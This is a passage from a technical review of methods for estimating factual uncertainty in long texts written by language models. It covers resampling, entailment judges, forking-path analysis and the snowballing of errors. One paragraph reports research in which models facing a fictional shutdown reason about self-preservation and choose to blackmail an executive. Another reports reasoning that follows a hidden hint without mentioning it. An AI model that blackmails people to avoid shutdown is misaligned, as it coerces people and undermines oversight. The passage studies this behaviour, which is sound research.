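| Qwen2 7B | 0.84, 0.66 | 0.82, 0.63 | 0.83, 0.64 |

GEN-BINARY beat GEN-MULTI by 0.17 to 0.19 in every comparison. It was also better calibrated. On biographies, its confidence differed from the share of true claims by an average of 10 to 14 percentage points, compared with 37 to 42 for GEN-MULTI. About 48% of the claims in Llama's biographies were true, so if GEN-MULTI's errors were all overconfidence, its average confidence score there was about 0.85.

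Some of this difference comes from how the scores are calculated. Under GEN-MULTI, a claim that one sample supports and 19 don't mention scores 1, the same as a claim that all 20 support. The score is also based on few samples when an aspect seldom comes up. If 10% of texts cover the architect's training, 20 samples will include two such texts on average, and there is a 12% chance that they include none, in which case the score is undefined. GEN-MULTI may therefore perform worse partly because its estimates are noisy, and not only because the omission of a claim is evidence about whether it is true. Comparing the two rules on claims that many samples address would help separate these explanations.

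### Three ways to read an entailment judge

Bouchard and colleagues compared three formulas that use a judge's probabilities instead of counts. Entailment, pₑ, corresponds to GEN-BINARY, because a silent sample adds almost nothing to the score. Non-contradiction, 1 − p꜀, corresponds to the rule that gave 0.9. Contrasted entailment, pₑ / (pₑ + p꜀), looks like GEN-MULTI but treats silence differently.

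LUQ also uses contrasted entailment. Zhang and colleagues left out the neutral label because they thought neutral sentences generally don't affect whether a response is factual. But the formula drops only the label, so a silent sample still counts in the average. Suppose the judge gives a silent sample probabilities of 0.02 for entailment, 0.01 for contradiction and 0.97 for neutral. The sample's score is then 0.67. If all five silent samples in the Sheffield example get this score, and the others get 1 or 0, the claim scores 0.73. If entailment is 0.01 and contradiction is 0.03 instead, each silent sample scores 0.25 and the claim scores 0.53. The claim's score depends heavily on the ratio between two numbers close to zero, even though the judge gives a probability of at least 0.96 in both cases that the sample doesn't address the claim.

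Bouchard and colleagues tested all three formulas on five models and two sets of prompts. These are the AUROCs for single claims:

| Model and texts | Entailment | Contrasted entailment | Non-contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, biographies | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, biographies | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o mini, biographies | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o, biographies | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
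| Llama 4 Maverick, biographies | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, science and geography | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, science and geography | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o mini, science and geography | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o, science and geography | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, science and geography | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.64 |

Entailment came first in all ten cases, although its lead for Llama 4's biographies is too small to show after rounding. On average, it beat contrasted entailment by about 0.02 and non-contradiction by about 0.06. The 0.02 margin is much smaller than GEN-BINARY's lead over GEN-MULTI. One likely reason is that contrasted entailment still partly penalizes claims that other samples leave out, since a sample that omits a well-supported claim and has a ratio of 0.5 lowers that claim's score. The two experiments also used different models,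 judges and numbers of samples.

### Obscure facts and invented ones

The results suggest that differences in which aspects of a topic the samples cover are not just noise. Models may mention well-known facts in most samples and obscure ones in few, and also be wrong more often about the obscure ones. If so, the omission of the architect's training from other samples isn't direct evidence about where she trained, but it does suggest that the claim concerns an obscure fact, which models more often get wrong.

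A constructed example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose that 60 of 100 claims are central and 40 are minor details. The central claims each appear in 80% of samples, and 95% of them are true. The minor details each appear in 20% of samples, and 70% of them are true. Within each group, true and false claims appear equally often, so a claim's frequency doesn't help predict whether it is true. Yet over the whole set, true claims appear in 60% of samples on average and false ones in 32%. Ranking all 100 claims by frequency gives an AUROC of 0.74, similar to the real results for biographies.

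Some evidence supports both links. Zhang and colleagues found that models were more accurate and less uncertain about better-known people, but this compares different people, not different facts about one person. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* reports that GEN-BINARY and GEN-MULTI gave the lowest average confidence to claims in the middle of a text. The paper suggests that this is because openings and endings contain general statements that recur in many samples, such as that a person is famous, while the middle contains details of the person's life and work that differ between samples.

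*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence about the second link. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people at lengths from 100 to 500 words. The share of true claims fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at about 500. Passages were not less accurate when more text came before them. But accuracy was 2 to 3 percentage points lower when the model wrote 400 words on one topic, such as a person's early life, than when it split them between two topics. The researchers conclude that the model uses its more reliable knowledge first and adds less certain details when it has to write more.

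Short samples would leave out many of those details, which fits the obscurity explanation. But the effect looks too small to explain the results by itself. If a 500-word biography repeats everything in the 100-word version and makes claims at the same rate throughout, about 89.5% of the added claims are true. Treating the first 100 words as central facts and the rest as minor details, as in the constructed example, gives an AUROC of only 0.55. Dividing claims more finely by obscurity would raise this figure, as would differences between famous and little-known subjects.

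Entailment's advantage may also come partly from aspects with several possible values, where a sample can leave a claim out and still disagree with it in substance. For example, a model may be guessing which award an architect won, when the architect could have won more than one. If five other samples each name a different award, entailment lowers the claim's score, GEN-MULTI drops the five samples, and non-contradiction counts them in the claim's favour.

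The labels may also favour entailment, because Bouchard and colleagues had the grader reject any claim containing information missing from the subject's Wikipedia article. A true but minor detail can therefore count as an error, and other samples often omit such details. Zhao and colleagues checked 786 claims from biographies with human annotators who could search the whole internet, and FactScore's labels matched the annotators' only 70% of the time. Zhao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to the limits of using a single Wikipedia page. For example, FactScore rejected a true statement about who directed *The Devil's Advocate* because it checked the page of an actor, Lanny Flaherty, instead of the page about the film.

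This bias probably exaggerates the benefit of penalising claims that other samples omit. It is unlikely to explain the whole benefit, because GEN-BINARY had a large lead even though its labels also drew on Google Search.

### How often true and false claims recur

The most direct test would compare how often true and false claims appear in other samples. The AUROC of a plain support score comes close. Fan, Duan and Xu (2026) measured it in *IUQ* for six models, with five samples per prompt. It averaged 0.833 on biographies and 0.723 on LongFact. On biographies, GPT-4o scored lowest, at 0.73, and Qwen2 highest, at 0.90. GPT-4o also scored lowest on biographies among the five models in Bouchard and colleagues' test. True claims tend to recur more often, but when a true and a false biographical claim from GPT-4o are paired, the false one scores higher roughly a quarter of the time.

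When Bouchard and colleagues discarded the lower-scoring half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, the share of true claims among those left rose from 72% to about 90%. This implies that about 54% of the discarded claims were true. Bouchard and colleagues don't tie these figures to one scoring method, but support scores generally produced the largest gains. So the claims that recur least are wrong far more often than the rest, but a user who deletes them may lose more true claims than false ones.

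False claims can also recur across samples. In an example from Fan and colleagues, a model gets a person's profession wrong and invents a whole biography to match. The samples closely resemble each other because they start from the same error. When the researchers asked about the profession separately, the model gave inconsistent answers. A support score would rate the invented details highly because they recur, and neither of the other rules would help, since no sample contradicts them.

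### When silence is a poor sign of error

Most claims are missing from most samples even when nothing is wrong. Bouchard and colleagues found 2.2 to 3.2 times as many distinct claims across all the samples for a prompt as in the original response. With ten samples of similar length, the average distinct claim would therefore appear in only about 3 to 4.5 of them. A true but minor claim, such as the year of the architect's marriage, could easily appear in one sample or none, and it would score low because few biographies would include the date.

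Length has a similar effect. A 100-word biography has room for fewer facts than a 500-word one, so any particular detail will probably appear in a smaller share of the short samples. But GPT-4o's short biographies were more accurate than its long ones. The same detail could therefore get a lower score from short samples even though they contain fewer errors, and a threshold chosen for one length may not suit another.

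The rule should fail most clearly when a prompt allows many topics. If a model is asked to describe an interesting building in Leeds, it might describe a different building in each of ten samples and get every fact right, but each claim would have almost no support from the other samples. Asking about a named building would remove most of this problem, which may be one reason support scores do well on biographies, where the prompt fixes the subject.

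Scores for whole answers provide some evidence of this weakness. When Bouchard and colleagues averaged the claim scores in each science or geography answer, non-contradiction correlated better than entailment with the share of true claims for all five models (0.34 to 0.58, compared with 0.09 to 0.50). On biographies, entailment did better for all five. The science and geography prompts covered the subjects with the longest Wikipedia articles in each category, so the models had many facts to choose from and few obscure subjects. Average support may therefore have depended more on how varied the answers were than on how accurate they were. This explanation is an inference, and Bouchard and colleagues suggest instead that averaging may have compounded the noise in the claim scores. The pattern also did not hold in the earlier comparison, where GEN-BINARY ranked whole answers better than GEN-MULTI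 for all three models on all three datasets.

A single score also doesn't show how many of the other samples contradict a claim and how many leave it out. The Sheffield example gets 0.4 with four samples in favour and one against, but a claim with four in favour and six against would get the same score. A program could report these counts alongside the score so that readers can tell the two cases apart. It could also ask the model directly about claims that most samples leave out. Fan and colleagues combined support with a check for contradictions between the text and the model's answers to separate questions. This raised the average AUROC from 0.833 to 0.864 on biographies and from 0.723 to 0.740 on LongFact. The method used about 47% more tokens than the graph-based method of Jiang and colleagues.

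## Resampling from successive points in a text

Regenerating a whole text many times shows how often a claim recurs, but not the point in the text after which the model almost always makes it. To find that point, a program can cut the text before each token in turn and have the model finish it many times from each cut. Cutting before the first token is the same as regenerating the whole text. Comparing the completions from successive cuts shows how the possible endings narrow as the model writes.

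### Forking paths analysis

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) resampled from successive points in a text to look for single tokens that change how it ends. The model wrote a base text by always choosing the most probable token. At each position, the researchers took up to ten tokens that had a probability of at least 5%. They added each token separately to the preceding text and had the model write 30 continuations each time. A second language model then extracted the final answer from every continuation.

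If o(t, w) is the distribution of final answers when token w stands at position t, the distribution for the whole position is a weighted average:

o(t) = Σ P(w | prefix) o(t, w)

Suppose the next token is either X, with probability 0.6, or Y, with probability 0.4. After X, 90% of continuations end in answer A, and after Y, 20% do. Before the token is drawn, the share of continuations that end in A is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. Drawing X raises that share to 0.9. The program checks for such jumps by measuring how far each o(t) is from the distribution at the start, and then estimating whether the resulting curve has a break.

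In one example, GPT-3.5 had to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. The right answer, Robin Tunney, was the most probable one until the 34th token. There the base text named Mia Sara, who was born on 19 June 1967, and almost every continuation after that gave her as the answer. Confidence in a single answer was about 40% at the first token and about 100% at the last, so resampling only the end of this text would not reveal the earlier uncertainty.

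Bigelow and colleagues analysed 30 texts for each of seven tasks. The last column of the table gives the estimated chance that the model finishes a text without drawing an alternative token that greatly changes the distribution of answers.

| Task | Texts with a jump | Average survival |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking coin flips | 0% | 0.20 |
| Joining the last letters of names | 63% | 0.30 |
| Algebra, multiple choice | 30% | 0.33 |
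| Arithmetic word problems | 27% | 0.18 |
| Exam questions in many subjects | 43% | 0.13 |
| Questions that combine several facts | 32% | 0.26 |
| Stories with two permitted endings | 7% | 0.27 |

Survival can be low even if the base text has no jump, because small risks accumulate. If each of 100 tokens has a 1.5% chance of being replaced by one that changes the outcome, only 22% of texts survive. But the survival estimates may be too low. The analysis weighted each sampled continuation by its probability, although sampling already makes probable continuations more frequent. Long texts differ enormously in probability, so a few of the 30 continuations could dominate a result.

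The method also requires generating many tokens. Sampling 30 continuations from every position in a 200-token text takes about 600,000 tokens, even with only one possible token at each position, and the total grows with the square of the text's length. Bigelow and colleagues used about a million tokens per text. By comparison, generating ten fresh versions of a 200-token text takes 2,000 tokens.

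### What a single final answer leaves out

All the continuations answer the same question, so H(aspect) is 0 and all the uncertainty is in the value. Two continuations can mention different facts in a different order and still agree, as long as both end with Robin Tunney. This removes the problem that made single regenerated sentences hard to compare.

A drawback is that the spread measures uncertainty about the final answer, not about each sentence. After naming Mia Sara, GPT-3.5 also said she was in a film she did not appear in. This second falsehood did not affect the curve because the answer was already settled. Sentences in a flat stretch of the curve can therefore be true or false.

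A biography has no final answer, but a program could search every continuation for the answer to a chosen question, such as where an architect was born. The same continuations could be used for several questions, but many would leave out the birthplace, as whole regenerated texts do. For open-ended text, Bigelow and colleagues suggest representing each continuation's meaning as a vector of numbers. Such a vector also changes when the topic does, so the original problem would return. Their story task avoided this problem by making every story end in one of two given ways.

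### Telling jumps from noise

With few continuations, the curve moves up and down even where the underlying probabilities have not changed. If half of all possible continuations end in answer A, the share of A among S samples has a typical error of √(0.25/S), so halving the error takes four times as many samples. The error is 9 percentage points for 30 samples, 3.5 for 200 and 1.6 for 1,000.

Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, tested whether this sampling error explains most of the movement. They used 100 multiple-choice questions and two models with 8 billion parameters, cutting Llama 3's answers at every token and a DeepSeek reasoning model's answers at every sentence. They sampled 200 continuations per branch, for a total of nearly 1.8 billion tokens. An AI agent, Silico, carried out the research and wrote the first draft under human direction.

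The test compared separate sets of continuations from the same point, using half the sum of the absolute differences between their answer shares. For two questions with 1,000 continuations per branch, this distance fell as S^−0.49, where S is the number of continuations, close to the S^−0.5 expected from sampling error alone. The full set of questions gave similar values. With 1,000 continuations, the curves were smooth except at a few sharp jumps, so most small movements in an analysis with fewer continuations are noise.

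Neighbouring positions usually have nearly the same distribution, so a program can pool their samples. It first divides the text wherever the distribution seems to jump, then averages the counts within each segment, giving nearby positions more weight. With resampling at every token and five continuations per branch, pooling was equivalent to taking 22 times as many samples. The factor fell to 7 with 30 continuations and 1.6 with 100. With resampling at every fourth token, the corresponding factors were 5, 3.3 and 1.

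Pooling and wider spacing save the least sampling near jumps, where accuracy matters most. Pooling helped near moderate jumps but not near large ones, and it was slightly less accurate than the raw counts near the largest. Spacing the cuts widely also blurs the jumps. With 30 continuations, the error near a jump rose from 0.07 with cuts at every fourth token to 0.16 with cuts at every sixteenth, which is about the level at which the analysis misses the jump.

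*Forking Fast* did not test open-ended outcomes, larger models or long texts. Llama's continuations had at most 400 tokens and DeepSeek's at most 1,536, and every answer fell into one of five categories. The square-root rule should hold for any outcome that a program can count, since it follows from independent sampling. The savings are less certain to carry over, because they depend on long stretches of text where the distribution hardly changes.

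### Which sentences steer a line of reasoning

Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before they answer, which makes resampling at every token impractical. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) resampled at sentence boundaries instead. They chose ten difficult mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and studied one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences.

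For each sentence, the model wrote 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it. The researchers then discarded replacements that were too similar to the original sentence. If p is the distribution of final answers after a different sentence and q the distribution after the original, the sentence's importance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them:

importance = Σ p(a) ln [p(a) / q(a)]

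One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model was at first on course to answer 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits. In the 13th sentence, the model decided to convert the number to decimal first, and the share of correct continuations rose sharply. If 80% of continuations were right with such a sentence and 30% without it, and the rest gave 20, the sentence's importance would be 0.3 ln (0.3/0.8) + 0.7 ln (0.7/0.2), or about 0.58.

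Sentences that stated a plan or expressed doubt about an earlier step had more influence than those that recalled a fact or did a calculation. An older test, which interrupts the model and makes it answer immediately, ranked calculations highest and did not detect the role of the 13th sentence. The results differ because a plan often determines which calculations follow, so by the time the model does the arithmetic, most continuations would have included it anyway.

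This measure finds influential sentences, which are not necessarily doubtful. It would also need a different filter to check facts. The program discards a replacement sentence if its vector is too similar to the original's, so it would probably discard a change from "born in 1931" to "born in 1934", which a fact-checker would want to keep.

A deleted idea can also return a few sentences later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore kept resampling until the idea no longer returned, and counted the attempts. They studied reasoning by four models in a fictional scenario where an AI system facing shutdown can blackmail an executive. Statements about self-preservation stopped returning after about one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail. Removing plans had a larger effect. All kinds of sentences had seemed about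 equally important before the researchers accounted for ideas that returned.

They also compared resampled sentences with inserted ones, which were written by hand or taken from other reasoning texts. In the blackmail scenario, 11% of the resampled sentences had no effect on the text around them, compared with 25% to 28% of the inserted ones. The resampled sentences also changed the final decision more. A model may ignore or correct a sentence that it would not have written itself, so tests that plant an error in a prefix can understate the effect of the model's own errors.

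### When the prefix contains an error

Another experiment by Macar and colleagues shows how a prefix can lead samples towards a false answer. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. For each of 40 questions where the hint worked, they selected a line of reasoning that reached the wrong answer without mentioning the hint. They then moved its opening sentences to a prompt without the hint and drew 100 continuations. The more sentences they moved, the more often the model gave the wrong answer. Nothing in the new prompt favoured that answer, so the samples agreed because of the prefix.

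Researchers had noticed earlier that models build on their own mistakes. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, collected questions that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often answered wrongly and then justified with further false claims. ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own mistakes when shown them separately, and GPT-4 recognised 87%. Some of the false claims therefore depended on the preceding text.

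It is less clear how far this affects ordinary long answers. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured how often one false claim followed another in texts by Qwen3 models. For the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one. The ratio rose to 1.71 for the model with 8 billion parameters, even though it made errors less often overall.

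Zhao and colleagues reached a different conclusion about biographies written by GPT-4o. They called the effect weak and short-lived because they found a correlation of only about 0.1 between errors in neighbouring claims, and none between claims further apart. But the two measurements are more similar than they seem. When about 9% of claims are false, a correlation of 0.1 means that roughly 18% of claims are false after a false claim and 8% after a true one, a ratio of more than 2.

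Neither figure proves that one error causes the next. Neighbouring claims often come from the same sentence or concern the same obscure episode, and the model may get several wrong because it knows little about that episode. Zhao and colleagues tested this directly by altering the first sentence of each biography, for example by changing Harrison Ford's birth date from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943. The share of true claims in the second sentence fell only from 92.0% to 91.5%. Over all the later sentences, it rose slightly from 90.8% to 91.2%.

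This is good evidence that a small factual slip doesn't spoil the rest of a biography, but weaker evidence about larger errors. Little in a biography depends on the exact day of birth, whereas a wrong profession affects nearly everything that follows. The errors were also planted, and a model may react less to planted errors than to its own.

Chakrabarti found that resampling produces less spread for later errors in a run of false claims, which could make those errors harder to detect. In four Qwen3 models, the average semantic entropy was 0.26 to 0.37 nats for the first false claim in a run and 0.17 to 0.26 nats for the false claims directly after it, a drop of 28% to 34%. There were nearly four times as many of these later claims as first ones. However, the comparison covers only false claims. If the entropy of true claims also falls as a text goes on, the score could still rank true and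 false claims as well as it does earlier in the text.

### Biographies that start true and turn false

If errors do build on one another, false claims should gather towards the end of a text. Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024), in *Know When To Stop*, looked for this pattern in 500 biographies by Llama 2 70B, a model that is now old. They called it semantic drift and scored it by finding the best place to divide a text into a true part and a false part:

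drift = max over k of ½ (share true among the first k claims + share false among the rest)

A text whose true claims all come before its false ones scores 1. The average score was 0.78, which the researchers consider very high compared with the 0.5 they expect from a mixed text. But taking the best division inflates the score. Llama's biographies average close to 44 claims, 20 of them true. A biography with those figures scores at least 0.78 if its first claim is true and the division may come right after it.

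The researchers' comparison with randomly reordered claims is a better guide, and it showed significant drift in more than 40% of the biographies. Newer models show a similar decline. Chakrabarti estimated that 11% of Qwen3 32B's claims were false at the start of answers to open-domain prompts, and that this share had more than doubled by the end.

Either of two causes could explain why errors become more common later in a text. Earlier errors may lead to later ones, or the model may mention its most reliable facts first. Zhao and colleagues favour the second explanation. If the model has merely run out of reliable facts, regenerated sentences should still vary, but if it is building on an earlier error, they may agree.

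Spataru and colleagues also tried to detect the decline. They calculated uncertainty from token probabilities for each of 4,516 sentences, and found little correlation with accuracy. Averaging over five resampled versions of each sentence didn't help. Comparing the sentence with freshly written biographies, using the BERTScore version of SelfCheckGPT, gave a correlation with accuracy of −0.41. This favours starting afresh, but the experiment changed both the measure and the prefix, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

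The fresh biographies also helped correct the text as the model wrote it. At each step, the model produced five versions of the next sentence, and the program kept the one that agreed best with the fresh biographies. This raised the share of true claims from 45% to 53%, with nearly as many claims per biography.

### Carrying doubt forward

Another approach is to keep the original text but lower confidence in claims that follow a doubtful one. Fan and colleagues do this in IUQ, the method that combines support from fresh texts with separate questions. For each claim, the model estimates how much its answers contradict that claim and the ones before it. If F is 1 minus the average contradiction, the doubt assigned to claim i is

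W(i) = Σ (1 − F(j)) e^(−λ(i − j)), summed over all claims j up to i

The exponential term gives earlier claims less weight the further back they are. Suppose the first three claims have F values of 0.17, 0.40 and 0.58, and the weight halves with each step. The third claim's own doubt is 0.42. The second claim adds 0.30 and the first adds 0.21, for a total of 0.93.

The published formula then defines uncertainty as W times the claim's support. A claim that no sample supports would therefore have an uncertainty of 0, which contradicts the paper's explanation that doubt should reduce the value of support. The program presumably combines W and support differently.

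Carrying doubt forward raised the average AUROC across four models only slightly, from 0.849 to 0.856 on biographies and from 0.733 to 0.738 on LongFact. Adding up all earlier doubt without decay lowered it to 0.812 and 0.727. These results fit the finding that errors are related mainly to their immediate neighbours, and suggest that most of IUQ's advantage comes from asking the questions separately.

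### Keeping the prefix or starting afresh

The F values above come from a biography of Rory Byrne, a car designer whom Llama 3.3 70B described as an Irish architect. All 11 claims in the biography were false. Three of the five sampled biographies supported the claim that he was an architect, and three supported the claim that he was a strong advocate of sustainable design. When asked for his profession separately, the model answered "architect" once and "civil engineer" twice.

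The claim about sustainable design scored 0.6 when the model wrote each text from the start, because it didn't always make him an architect. If the program had kept the opening sentence and regenerated only the rest, every version would probably have been about an architect, and the score could have been close to 1. Resampling the whole text measures how likely the model is to make a claim at all, while regenerating from a prefix measures how likely it is to make the claim given what it has already written. Scores for claims after the opening sentence would therefore not reflect the model's uncertainty about his profession.

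Fresh texts leave out many of the original's claims, and they can't show which sentence determined the answer. Comparing them also won't reveal a mistake that most of them share, as three of the five did here. Resampling from successive points in the original can locate that sentence, but it requires far more computation and a question whose answer the program can extract from every continuation.

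Asking the model a separate question avoids some of these problems if the prompt leaves out the earlier text, which Farquhar and colleagues included. A question that gives Byrne's full name makes sense without the biography, and in this case asking it alone revealed the uncertainty that the first sentence had hidden.

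## What spread says about error, and what it cannot say

The model gave two different answers when asked separately for Rory Byrne's profession, which was a good reason to doubt the biography. But the disagreement alone couldn't show that both answers were wrong. What we can conclude from spread depends on whether the sampled answers could all be true and how often the model repeats its mistakes.

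### What follows from disagreement

In the earlier birth-year example, five samples gave 1931, three gave 1934 and two gave 1928. The architect was born in only one year. If it was 1931, five samples are wrong. If it was 1934, seven are wrong, and if it was 1928, eight are. If it was some other year, all ten are wrong. At least half of the samples are therefore wrong, whatever the truth is. For values that exclude one another, the general rule is

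share of wrong samples ≥ 1 − share of the most common value

The rule requires no reference source, but it doesn't identify which samples are wrong, and even the most common value may be wrong. If all ten samples give 1931, the right-hand side is 0, which doesn't show whether all ten are right or all ten repeat the same mistake.

The rule also holds for the model's probabilities. If its most likely year has a probability of 0.5, at least half of its draws will be wrong in the long run. Ten samples tend to understate this minimum error rate, because the most common answer's share of a small sample is on average higher than the probability of the model's most likely answer.

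*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar limit from entropy. When only one answer is right, high entropy means that no answer, including the right one, can have a very high probability. The birth-year samples have an entropy of 1.03 nats. With three possible values, a distribution with that entropy can put at most 51% on any one of them, so at least 49% of draws are wrong. With ten, it can put up to 77% on one value, and the minimum share of wrong draws falls to 23%. The share of the most common value therefore sets a tighter limit on error than the entropy does.

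Both limits apply only to values that exclude one another, so a sample that gives no value doesn't count as a rival. In the earlier example, four biographies had the architect training in Sheffield, one had her training in Leeds, and five didn't say. If she trained in only one city, the rule shows only that at least one of the five biographies naming a city is wrong. The support score of 0.4 doesn't mean that 60% of the biographies are wrong.

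The rule fails completely when several values can be true at once, as with the earlier samples about the architect's children, libraries and studies. Asking the same question each time doesn't always help, because some questions have many correct answers, such as a request to name an animal that lives in the desert.

Even where the rule holds, the most common answer can be right when a large share of the samples are wrong. Nakkiran and colleagues had base models reason step by step through school arithmetic problems. The most common answer was almost always right, although its share of the samples was well below 100%.

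### Four combinations of spread and truth

A claim can be true or false, and its samples can agree or differ, which gives four combinations:

| | True claim | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Low spread** | Known fact: every sample names Portugal as the home of fado music | Consistent error: every sample says that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon |
| **High spread** | Harmless variety: asked for one part of the fire triangle, the model names heat, fuel or oxygen | Confabulation: the model gives a protein a different function each time |

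The fado and protein examples come from Farquhar and colleagues' experiments with Llama 2 70B. The protein was STARD10, which transports lipids. The model's main answer was that it regulates a signalling pathway called mTOR, while other sampled answers were that it organises the cell's skeleton or controls cell division.

A reader can observe how much a claim varies across samples, but not whether it is true. Claims with low spread include both known facts and consistent errors. High spread occurs with confabulations and harmless variety, and also with some lucky guesses.

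### When different answers are all acceptable

Correct answers can vary a lot, as when a model is asked to name one component of the fire triangle. Tomov and colleagues counted how often Wikipedia connects each component with the triangle, and found shares of 36% for fuel, 35% for heat and 29% for oxygen. A model that answered in these proportions would always be right, yet its answers would have an entropy of about 1.1 nats, slightly more than in the birth-year example.

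*Variability Need Not Imply Error* tests its alternative measure, the share of samples that a judge considers adequate, on OPT models with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters. The tasks were answering questions about a passage, answering ambiguous general-knowledge questions, and predicting the next word of a text. The measure separated right answers from wrong ones better than semantic entropy did in every comparison except the 13-billion-parameter model on the general-knowledge questions, where most of the variation was only in wording.

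For 50 ambiguous questions about passages, people also grouped the answers by meaning, which removed the automatic judge's mistakes from semantic entropy. The adequacy measure still did better than semantic entropy, even with an automatic judge. Better grouping therefore can't solve the problem, because the answers really do differ in meaning.

The comparison isn't quite even, though, because the adequacy judge checks each answer against the passage or its own knowledge, whereas semantic entropy only compares the answers with one another. The judge-based measure also did better on unambiguous questions, which the paper attributes to catching errors that the model makes confidently. Some of its advantage therefore comes from fact-checking, which is only as reliable as the judge's knowledge.

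Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, separated the effects of variety and ignorance more carefully. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question has a single right answer, one asks for any one of several right answers (such as either of the main factions in the English Civil War), and one is too vague to answer. They tested three instruction-tuned models with 8 to 14 billion parameters.

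The models were right on 65% to 69% of the single-answer questions and 71% to 77% of those with several answers. Yet uncertainty scores correlated most strongly with correctness on the single-answer questions.

When a question was vague, the models usually picked one interpretation and answered confidently instead of asking what the user meant. If a model picks the same interpretation in every sample, the spread is low even though the question has no definite answer. Still, methods that rely purely on agreement often did best when Goloburda and colleagues mixed all three types of question.

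### Missing knowledge and variety in the question

Epistemic uncertainty is doubt that comes from missing knowledge, and more training data could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is variation in the answers that comes from the question itself. For example, a question that asks for one component of the fire triangle has three correct answers, and more data would not change that. Farquhar and colleagues don't separate the two kinds, and say that doing so would help to extend their approach.

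Tomov and colleagues define the split by comparing the model's distribution of answers, p, with a true distribution, p*:

CE(p*, p) = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p)

The left-hand side is the total uncertainty, measured as cross-entropy. H(p*) is the part due to variety among the correct answers, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence is the part due to missing knowledge. If the architect was born in 1931, H(p*) is 0 and the divergence is −ln 0.5, or 0.69 nats. If a model names the parts of the fire triangle in the true proportions, H(p*) is 1.1 nats and the divergence is 0.

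Resampling one model can estimate p, the model's distribution over answers, but not p*, the true distribution. Suppose that three answers have shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in p. If p* has the same shares, the model has no missing knowledge and the divergence is zero. If the third answer is the only right one, the divergence is −ln 0.2, or 1.61 nats. The shares in p are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only those shares can distinguish the two cases. Tomov and colleagues prove this for any number of answers.

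In the proof, answers are labels without content, but a judge can also read what they say. Anyone who knows that people are born only once can see that the birth years 1931 and 1934 cannot both be right, so the difference between them is not harmless variety. This knowledge comes from the meaning of the question, not from the amount of spread. Reading the answers helps less when they are compatible, because compatible answers can still be false.

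In *Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling*, Park and Cho (2025) give the example of a request to name a way of measuring the Hubble constant, the rate at which the universe expands. One model might suggest using exploding stars in one sample and light bent by gravity in another, and both methods are real. A model that lacks the knowledge might propose studying "intergalactic neutrino winds". That answer doesn't contradict the real methods, so a contradiction test wouldn't flag it.

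Park and Cho define the split differently. They count all the entropy of one model's answers as aleatoric, and measure missing knowledge by how far that model differs from other models that could have been trained on the same data. Under this definition, the spread over the three birth years would count as aleatoric even though it plainly comes from missing knowledge. The same label can therefore mean different things in different papers.

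Another way to look for missing knowledge is to ask the model a question, then include its answer in a second prompt that asks for another. If correct answers to the question are independent of one another, any influence of the first answer on the second suggests that the model lacks knowledge. Tomov and colleagues tested a method of this kind on questions with several valid answers. On one dataset, it correctly ranked only 53% to 60% of pairs of questions by how much knowledge the model was missing, where guessing gives 50%.

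Semantic entropy did no better on that dataset, at 52% to 59%, compared with 73% to 91% on trivia questions with one answer. These results may exaggerate the problem for someone looking for false claims. Because the test uses Wikipedia's counts as the true distribution, it scores a model that names oxygen too often as lacking knowledge, even if the model never gives a wrong answer.

*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) proposes predicting ambiguity separately. A program can then send ambiguous and unambiguous questions to different error detectors, so the same spread can mean different things for the two kinds of question.

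### From agreement to truth

The bound shows that disagreement among samples is evidence of error, but resampling methods also treat agreement as evidence of truth. That second inference has to depend on how models behave on average, because it doesn't follow logically when ten samples can all repeat the same mistake.

Tomov and colleagues show when the step is reasonable for questions with one right answer. A model's loss on a question is −ln of the probability it gives the right answer. If the model puts at least 95% on a wrong answer, at most 5% is left for the right one, so its loss is at least 3.0 nats. A model with a low average loss therefore can't make many such mistakes. For example, if the average loss is 0.5 nats and the model is at least 95% confident on 60% of questions, at most 0.5 / (3.0 × 0.6), or about 28%, of those confident answers are wrong. Calculating this limit requires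 questions with known answers, and it doesn't show which confident answers are wrong.

Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, tested the assumption directly. They split it into three versions, each of which predicts that the average similarity in the middle column is higher than in the last:

| Version | Correct answers compared with | Wrong answers compared with |
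|---|---|---|
| Sim-Correct | other correct answers | correct answers |
| Sim-Separate | other correct answers | other wrong answers |
| Sim-Any | all other answers | all other answers |

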